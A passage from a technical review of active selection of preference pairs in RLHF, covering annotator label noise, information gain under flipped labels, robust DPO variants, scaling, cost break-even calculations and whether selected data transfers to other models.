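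Systematic bias pushes many annotators in the same direction. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators rated a news article's first three sentences higher on average than the human-written summary, 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The first three sentences were also about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68. This preference for length is a bias only if readers don't want the extra detail. If it is a bias, collecting more labels will not average it out, and every member of an ensemble trained on those labels will learn it, so it will not show up as disagreement between members.

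Lasting disagreement occurs when people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons on which annotators disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and traced many of the disagreements to personal taste, such as how much detail a response should give. If half the annotators prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, a single reward model can only predict 50%. The disagreement then looks like aleatoric uncertainty, even though anyone who knew which annotator was answering could predict the label quite well.

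It is uncertain how much of the total comes from lasting disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four fifths of their annotators and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the new annotators' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose labels they were trained on. This small drop suggests that annotators from the same vendors, working to the same instructions, mostly share one standard, though the public may be more divided.

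### What random flips cost

Suppose an annotator flips every label with probability $\epsilon$. If a reward model predicts that the first response is preferred with probability $p$, the recorded label will favour that response with probability

$$p' = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p.$$

Pair A from the first section had predictions of 0.1 and 0.9. A 30% flip rate moves them to 0.34 and 0.66. The average prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy of each individual prediction rises from 0.47 to 0.925 bits. The expected information gain therefore falls from 0.53 to 0.075 bits, about a seventh of its original value.

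The table gives the expected information gain, in bits, for pair A and two other pairs.

| Flip rate | Predictions 0.1 and 0.9 | Predictions 0.36 and 0.64 | Predictions 0.01 and 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.057 | 0.089 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 30% | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

All three pairs lose information, but pair A still provides far more than the other two. When predictions are close to 0.5, the gain shrinks by a factor of about $(1-2\epsilon)^2$, which is 0.16 at a 30% flip rate. Labels on random pairs lose information in the same way. If a selection rule needed 3,000 labels where random selection needed 30,000, and each label carried 16% as much information, the totals would rise to roughly 19,000 and 190,000. The selection rule would still need a tenth as many labels, but the number of labels saved would grow from 27,000 to about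 170,000.

The last column shows how uniform flips can change the ranking. Without flips, the pair with predictions of 0.01 and 0.21 has a higher information gain than the pair with 0.36 and 0.64, because a label favouring the first response would be strong evidence for the second reward model. When 10% of labels are flipped, such a label is often a mistake, and the pair with 0.36 and 0.64 ranks higher.

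Noise also makes repeated questions less wasteful. Without flips, three labels on pair A give 0.86 bits, about half of the 1.59 bits they would give with no overlap. With 30% flips, they give 0.20 of a possible 0.23 bits. The near-duplicates that hurt BALD on Reddit posts should therefore do less harm when annotators are very unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labels matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label, but they usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

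### How noise can remove the advantage

The tenfold ratio holds only if selected and random pairs are equally noisy. Suppose random selection typically yields pairs with predictions of 0.3 and 0.7, where a label gives 0.12 bits, while a selection rule yields pairs like A, where a label gives 0.53. Each selected label then gives about 4.5 times as much information as a random one. If annotators flip 10% of labels on the random pairs but 30% on the selected ones, both sets of predictions become 0.34 and 0.66. Each label then gives 0.075 bits in either case, so selection has no advantage.

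Label noise is plausibly concentrated on uncertain examples. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), a study of classification, notes that the examples a model is most uncertain about typically have noisier labels. It proposes choosing examples that maximise information gain while keeping the expected noise below a limit. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests label flips that are uniform and flips that are concentrated on close calls, and considers the second more realistic. The flipped labels compare the strength of two preferences and are not ordinary preference labels.

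A learner that ignores flips will also draw the wrong conclusions from its labels. If the annotator prefers the first response in the pair with predictions of 0.01 and 0.21, a learner that assumes no flips will treat the second reward model as 21 times as credible as the first. With a 30% flip rate, the second model should be only 1.3 times as credible. The learner may then have too little uncertainty left to ever select a similar pair again. Random selection can also produce the misleading label, but it will keep sampling similar pairs.

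Training on noisy labels corrects part of this. When *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in several preference datasets, the reward models stayed fairly accurate and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 with no added noise to 0.086 with 30% flips. An ensemble retrained after each batch may therefore learn to lower its confidence suitably when flips are uniform. Learning that some kinds of pair are much noisier than others will be harder, especially from the few labels available early on.

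### Whether informative pairs are harder to judge

A pair can be informative even when annotators would usually agree on it. Under either of the two reward models for pair A, two annotators would agree 82% of the time, but the learner doesn't know which response they would choose.

Some selection rules choose harder pairs than others. In the previous section's example with four responses, double Thompson sampling compares the two best. Two annotators would agree on that pair 52% or 57% of the time, depending on which of the two reward models is right. They would agree 61% or 91% of the time on infomax's pair, and 88% or 99% on DeltaUCB's. Noise concentrated on close calls should therefore hurt double Thompson sampling most and DeltaUCB least. It would also affect Zhao and Jun's rule, which aims to settle every ranking and keeps returning to close pairs.

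Some human data support the link between close comparisons and noise. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. Any online learner needs labels for the harder kind of comparison, whether it selects pairs or draws them at random. In the three-day retest, people repeated their choice in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%) where they had called one response much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

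*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) comes closer to testing ensemble disagreement. Three language models judged pairs of grammar corrections, and four people then judged 50 pairs on which the models had agreed unanimously and 50 on which they had split two to one. The people agreed with one another less often on the split pairs. When they reached a consensus, it matched the models' majority label on 57.9% of the split pairs and 77.4% of the unanimous ones. These percentages appear to come from only 19 and 31 pairs, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, selecting pairs on which models disagree also selects pairs on which people disagree.

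*STATe-of-Thoughts* found that agreement on persuasiveness did not rise with the gap in quality between paired items. Agreement was 58% for small gaps, 52% for medium gaps and 58% for large ones. A language model estimated the gaps, so the result may only show that its scores poorly predict which pairs people find difficult.

Questions can also get harder during a run. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020), where people compared images, an active algorithm selected difficult questions more often in the second half of its runs, presumably because it had already resolved the easy ones. If preference selection behaves similarly, a pilot with a few hundred labels would underestimate the noise later in the project.

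Difficult pairs still have some value. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward models less than confident ones did, but leaving out the low-confidence labels made the models worse. Those labels had already been paid for, whereas a developer choosing what to label next has to compare a difficult pair with an easier one that would use the same part of the budget.

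### Label savings with different annotators

The table shows the savings from earlier sections alongside each annotator's consistency. The first two annotators had no randomness. For the human labels, consistency is the agreement between two people.

| Annotator | Same label twice | Study | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | 100% | Das and colleagues, film reviews | At least 87% |
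| Reward model without randomness | 100% | Liu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 50–80% |
| GPT-4 | Over 90% | Muldrew and colleagues, film reviews | About 26–40% |
| People | About 72% | Melo and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 33% |
| Reward model sampling from Bradley-Terry | About 62% | Dwaracherla and colleagues, requests for help | About 90% |

The savings don't fall steadily as noise rises, but the studies also differ in their tasks, baselines and selection rules. The large saving in the last row came with very inconsistent labels, but the noise in them matched the learner's noise model. The same amount of noise might reduce the saving more if it came from flipped labels or was concentrated in the selected pairs.

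The selection studies described here don't measure the effect of noise, which would require varying the flip rate alone and finding the saving over random selection at each rate. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) describes label noise as rarely studied in active learning generally. *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tested it in text classification, where its best method, HAST, lost only a little accuracy when up to 20% of the labels were wrong. That result may not carry over to preference data, because comparing two responses from one model involves more close calls than classifying texts.

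Annotator noise doesn't seem to explain the null result of Oh and colleagues. If noisy labels had been hiding a real advantage, it should have appeared with their GPT-5 annotators, but random selection did better there too.

### Robust training and the choice of annotator

Training methods designed for noisy labels could make selection more reliable, but they also help random selection. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduces rDPO, which corrects the DPO loss for flipped labels. The correction assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice the paper tunes it by cross-validation. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compared rDPO and several other methods with ordinary DPO on the same data, without active selection. With 30% of labels flipped, rDPO won only 48% and 42% of comparisons on the two datasets. PLC-DPO, the study's own method, won 72% and 70%, and ROPO won 69% on both.

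A study of selection with noisy labels should therefore use a robust loss for both the selected and the random labels. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether a gain came from the choice of pairs or from the loss.

Flipped labels also hurt ordinary DPO less than the loss of information might suggest. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that DPO's win rate on a planning task was 83.0% with 10% flips, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. Going from 10% to 30% flips reduces the factor $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ from 0.64 to 0.16. If this is like having a quarter as many labels, each halving lowered the win rate by about 1.7 points. A selection rule that doubled the information in every label would then have raised the win rate by only about 2 points, similar to many of the gains reported for selection under DPO.

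The probability of a flip can also vary from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a second model to estimate it, partly from the reward margin, and uses the estimate in the DPO loss. A selection rule could use the same estimate to avoid pairs whose labels are likely to be wrong. In the study, however, the second model needed a warm-up period before its estimates were useful, so they may not help early in selection, when there are very few labels.

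Selecting the annotator is another option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a comparison's information value depends on who answers it. Suppose annotator $j$ prefers the first response with probability $p = \sigma(\gamma_j u)$, where $u$ is the reward gap and $\gamma_j$ measures reliability. The information about the gap is then $\gamma_j^2\,p(1-p)$. On a near-tie, an annotator with $\gamma = 2$ gives four times as much information as one with $\gamma = 1$. At a gap of 4, the reliable annotator almost always gives the same answer, so the less reliable one gives about 13 times as much information about the size of the gap. The reliable annotator is still the right choice for deciding only which response is better.

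*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* chooses conversations and annotators together, using D-optimal design. A project that does this has to learn how reliable its annotators are. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by giving annotators a shared set of comparisons, which made up 10–20% of each person's work.

### Stored answers and new ones

Melo and colleagues, Gleave and Irving, and Zhao and Jun all used labels that people had given before an algorithm selected any questions. In the language model experiments described here that collected new labels, the labels came from a reward model or a language model. So none of these studies tested how people respond to questions that an algorithm has selected for them.

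The main obstacle to using human labels is their cost. Muldrew and colleagues call them impractical for their experiments, which they had to repeat for each dataset, method and random seed. With four methods and nine seeds, the main experiments needed about 46,000 training labels, although no single run used more than 768.

Replaying a stored dataset keeps the original annotators' mistakes, which is an advantage over a simulation without label noise. But as Zhao and Jun note, each dataset contains only one realisation of the noise. Their 50 runs use different splits into training and test data, but the same label for each pair. Averaging over the runs therefore doesn't show how much the result would change if the same people labelled the pairs again. An algorithm also can't get a second label for a pair that has only one stored.

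Noise in the test labels also makes gains look smaller. If annotators agree 72% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, each test label matches the majority view about 83% of the time. A reward model that gets 3 points better at predicting the majority view will appear to improve by only 2 points.

Some experiments remove human errors before testing selection. *RLTHF* (2025) uses stored human labels and prioritizes pairs that are hard to annotate, but it found incorrect human labels mixed in with these pairs. It trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's predictions, which was 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of the Reddit data. The revised labels became the ground truth for all its experiments. Reversing the labels improved DPO training, so it probably corrected more errors than it introduced. But it also removed much of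 the noise that the selection method would otherwise have had to handle.

A stored dataset can't show how selection changes the annotators' work either. Random selection mixes easy and hard comparisons, while a selective algorithm may send annotators many hard ones in a row. They might slow down and read more carefully, or tire and start guessing. A developer could check by including some random pairs in every batch, having two annotators label a sample of both the random and the selected pairs, and comparing the agreement rates.

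## Whether the gains hold at scale and repay their cost

Developers considering selection will often have more labels to collect, or a larger model to train, than in the experiments. The advantage of selection could grow or shrink with the number of labels, the size of the language model, or the number of candidates the algorithm chooses from. The table gives the largest comparisons of selected and random labels among the studies discussed so far.

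| Scale | Largest comparison |
|---|---|
| Labels | 272,000 from a language model, about 24,000 from people |
| Language model | 9 billion parameters when trained, 140 billion when frozen under a small reward model |
| Candidates | 100 responses per prompt, or 92,858 pairs in a fixed pool |

### More labels

If performance keeps rising with selected labels but levels off with random ones, the label saving grows with scale. Asghari and colleagues use this reasoning to project a thousandfold saving from a tenfold one. The opposing argument is that the advantage will shrink because, given enough random labels, the model will eventually learn whatever it would have learned from selected ones. Both arguments depend on how fast ordinary RLHF improves with more data.

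Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models and concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. Asghari and colleagues cite this as evidence that RLHF gains little from much more preference data, but the extra data in Hou and colleagues' plateau was prompts for reinforcement learning, which needed no preference labels. They had already trained the reward model when they added these prompts, more than 200,000 in all. Scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly and then flattened, even though the reward kept climbing.

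Hou and colleagues found that a reward model kept improving as they added labels to its training set. They used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each. The reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 answers to new problems. Its picks improved as either number increased, and almost linearly with the number of questions. For the same total number of solutions, adding questions worked better than adding solutions per question. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so they were probably much cleaner than human preferences.

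The language model benefited less than the reward model. Hou and colleagues report that the gains from reinforcement learning lagged well behind the gains from picking the best of several answers. Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest a similar difference. With random selection, the gain after DPO was only 0.006 higher with 272,000 prompts than with 61,000, while the gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.082 higher, though the two prompt sets also differ in content. Studies that measure the language model will therefore tend to find a flatter curve for random selection, and so a larger label saving, than studies that measure the reward model.

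When random selection improves more slowly with added labels, it needs a larger multiple of the labels to match information-gain selection, even if the selection rule gets no better. Suppose information-gain selection keeps a steady two-point lead. Random selection needs twice as many labels to match it when each doubling adds two points, but 16 times as many when each doubling adds only half a point. Few developers would buy 16 times as many labels for two points, so most of the labels counted as saved at that stage are ones they wouldn't have bought anyway.

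Later work gives another reason to expect selection to matter more as data grows. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests Pre-PPO, a way of choosing prompts for reinforcement learning. Raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. If most of the extra prompts are poor, leaving them out helps more in a large collection than in a small one. But this experiment, like the plateau in reinforcement learning, concerns prompts and not preference labels.

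### Larger language models

Hou and colleagues also found that larger language models gained less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' view that selection adds little after strong pretraining. If selection raised each gain by a quarter, it would add 1.1 points for the smaller model and about half a point for the larger.

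A smaller gain in performance doesn't imply a smaller label saving, though. If the larger model needs 20,000 random labels to gain its 1.9 points but only 10,000 selected ones, selection still halves the number of labels. Hou and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed while the language model grew, and they suspect that errors in the reward model limit what RLHF can achieve. If so, a larger language model might benefit more from well-chosen labels, because they would correct those errors.

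Labels are also likely to cost more as models improve. Asghari and colleagues expect responses to become too complex for people to compare without help from AI. Even if selection saved a smaller share of the labels for a stronger model, it could save more money.

The existing tests don't settle whether the advantage grows or shrinks as models get larger. Among the studies discussed here that compare selected with random preference labels, the largest language model trained was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma used by Asghari and colleagues. Melo and colleagues found a steady saving of about a third with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, but they trained only small reward networks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the large-margin rule lost its advantage as the models grew.

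None of these studies describes a released product trained with active selection. The released open models that Melikidze and colleagues give as examples were trained with fixed recipes. For Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, developers had a judge score several responses to each prompt, then applied the same pairing rule throughout. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, they paired responses from a large and a small model, without a judge. Asghari and colleagues come closer to production in that they took their prompts from a collection Google routinely uses for post-training.

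### More candidates

A larger pool gives the algorithm more extreme candidates to choose from, but with diminishing returns. If the rewards for a prompt's responses are normally distributed, the best and worst of 16 responses differ by 3.5 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 100 differ by 5.0. The gap is 42% wider, but the developer has to generate more than six times as many responses. A larger pool also contains more near-duplicates and more odd responses, which a rule that selects only for uncertainty is liable to pick.

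Melikidze and colleagues also ran their wide-gap rule, DRTS, on the 15 smallest models alone. The table compares that result with those for the three pools described earlier. It also shows each pool's share of the 30 models' combined parameters, which is only a rough guide to the compute needed to generate responses because some of the largest models use a fraction of their parameters for each word.

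| Pool | Mean gain after DPO | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.112 | 100% |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 | 72% |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 | 4% |
| 15 largest | +0.017 | 96% |

The ten-model pool writes a third as many responses as the full one, but it probably saves much less than two thirds of the computing, because it keeps the five largest models. Its results fell furthest below the full pool's on AlpacaEval 2. It also did slightly worse on TruthfulQA but slightly better on GSM8K and IFEval, so its average gain across those three benchmarks was about the same as the full pool's. The 15 smallest models kept about two thirds of the gain and may use only a small fraction of the computing, so they might be a better starting point for a developer with a limited budget.

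### When selection pays

Selection pays when the money it saves on labels exceeds what it adds in computing and delay:

$$(N_r - N_s)\,p > N_s\,c + R\,w.$$

Here $N_r$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of random and selected labels needed to reach the same performance. $p$ is the full price of a random label, including the cost of writing two responses, and $c$ is the extra computing that each selected label requires. $R$ is the number of extra rounds of labelling, and $w$ is the cost of retraining and waiting in each round. If the rounds cost nothing, the condition becomes

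$$\frac{N_r}{N_s} > 1 + \frac{c}{p},$$

so the saving needed to break even depends on how the extra computing compares with the price of a label.

Melikidze and colleagues report their computing time in enough detail to estimate $c$. Writing 30 responses to each of about 61,000 prompts took roughly 600 GPU hours, scoring them all with the judge took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. Per prompt, that is 35.5 GPU seconds for writing the responses and 1.9 for the selection. In practice the judge would score only the two selected responses, which takes 2.4 GPU seconds. A selected label therefore takes about 40 GPU seconds, while a random one takes about 5 because only two responses have to be written and scored.

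The next table converts these times to dollars, assuming that a GPU costs $4 an hour and that an expert paid $90 an hour spends ten minutes on each comparison. The GPT-4o price comes from Geng and colleagues, who estimated that the GPT-4o annotation in an existing preference dataset cost about $10,000. If that paid for 272,000 prompts, the size of the Tülu 3 set, each prompt cost about 4 cents.

| Annotator | Random label | Selected label | Ratio needed to break even |
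|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B on the developer's own GPUs | $0.005 | $0.044 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | $0.039 | $0.078 | 2.0 |
| Human expert | $15.00 | $15.04 | 1.003 |

With DPO, the two wide-gap rules of Melikidze and colleagues reduced the number of pairs by a factor of at least 6 to 12. This saving clearly exceeds the cost of selection when GPT-4o is the annotator, and roughly equals it when the judge runs on the developer's own GPUs. For reward models the factor was only about 1.5, which is too small to cover the cost with either language model but more than enough when an expert labels the pairs.

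These figures leave out the cost of training on the labels. Training on 10,000 pairs instead of 60,000 also saves computing, which lowers the break-even ratio. A smaller pool of candidates would lower it further. When writing a response costs as much as judging one, as it did here, the break-even ratio is roughly one plus a quarter of the number of candidates, so it would be about 5 with 16 candidates.

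DeltaQwen, which always pairs a large model with a small one, is cheaper than even cheap labels because it needs no annotator and only two responses per prompt. It gives poor results for reward models, so it doesn't replace labels there.

The slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured also seems to cost little. Their rule added 172 seconds to each cycle on one GPU. If a cycle labels 64 pairs, that adds about 0.3 cents per label at the same GPU price, less than a tenth of the GPT-4o price above. The rule's lack of a consistent gain over random selection is therefore a stronger objection than its cost.

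### Waiting, retraining and checking

With human experts, the cost of collecting labels in rounds matters far more than the cost of computing. Suppose random selection needs 3,000 expert labels and information-gain selection needs 2,000, the one-third saving that Melo and colleagues found. At $15 per label, information-gain selection saves $15,000 on labels, while the candidates cost about $80. If the labels are collected in 20 rounds of 100, the method saves money overall as long as each extra round costs less than about $750. A team that would otherwise get all its labels in one delivery might easily lose more than that by waiting a day for each batch.

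Small batches slow data collection. Asghari and colleagues update their models after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. A simulated annotator answers immediately, but experts who returned one batch a day would take most of a year. A developer could send out larger batches or have many annotators work in parallel, but larger batches lead to more redundant labels and use responses from an older version of the model.

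Retraining the reward model from scratch in each round also adds compute. If every round adds the same number of labels and the model retrains on all the labels collected so far, 20 rounds require 10.5 times as much training as a single run at the end. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by updating the existing models a little after each batch. Their uncertainty estimates also take little extra compute, since the 100 ensemble members add well under 5% to the reward model's parameters.

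A developer also can't tell whether selection is working without some random labels to compare it with. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, point out that collecting enough of them for a proper test would defeat the purpose of selection. In the example above, 1,000 random labels would cost $15,000, the entire saving. Those labels could also train the model, but they would leave much less to gain from selection. A developer has to pick a selection rule before seeing the results, whereas researchers can compare several on the same stored data and report the best.

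### Using the labels for another model

Preference data often outlasts the model it was collected for. In a 2009 survey quoted in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), Burr Settles wrote that data selected by an active learner may be less useful for a different kind of model, because the learner selects examples that suit its own weaknesses and so produces a biased sample.

Lowell and colleagues tested this with three older kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine, a convolutional network and an LSTM. They used each classifier's uncertainty to select training examples from four datasets, then trained all three classifiers on each selection and averaged the results over ten runs. When the selected examples made up 20% of the pool, classifiers trained on their own selections beat those trained on random examples in 10 of 12 cases, but classifiers trained on another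 classifier's selection did so in only 10 of 24. On film reviews, for instance, the LSTM was 67.2% accurate with random examples and 65.1% with those selected using the support vector machine.

Transfer worked better in the same study's other task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Examples chosen by a different model beat random sets of the same size in all four cases, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

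Language models today resemble one another more than those classifiers did. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) finds that data selected using one pretrained transformer generally transfers reasonably well to another, although on most datasets it works for some pairs of models and fails for others. Transfer was more reliable when the two models would have selected examples in a similar order. A developer may therefore lose little by moving to a slightly larger model from the same family, but moving to a different family is riskier.

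There is little evidence from preference data. The experiments of Melikidze and colleagues involve one kind of transfer, because an ensemble on top of a Qwen-based reward model chose the pairs and a Llama model learned from them. Pairs chosen for a wide quality gap trained the Llama model much better than random pairs did, while pairs chosen by infomax trained it worse than random pairs. One possible reason is that a quality gap is a property of the two responses, so any model can learn from it, whereas uncertainty is specific to the model choosing the pairs. But the team didn't train a second language model on the same pairs, and infomax had other problems in that experiment.

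Two other results differ on whether data selected for one model also suits another. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that prompts chosen with a small model also improved a large one, which significantly beat the baseline. In Lin and colleagues' side experiment, however, the data subset that worked best for one version of Gemma 2B worked worst for another.

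Preference labels collected online also become less useful when a developer replaces the model in training, because the stored comparisons no longer represent the kinds of response the new model writes. This happens with randomly selected pairs too, but a selective algorithm has also chosen its pairs based on where the old reward model was uncertain.

Reusing the labels for a later model can cancel the saving from selection. In the example with experts, the developer who used selection has 2,000 labels instead of 3,000. If those labels are worth no more to the next model than random ones, the developer would have to buy another 1,000 to make up the difference, which would cost the $15,000 that selection saved.
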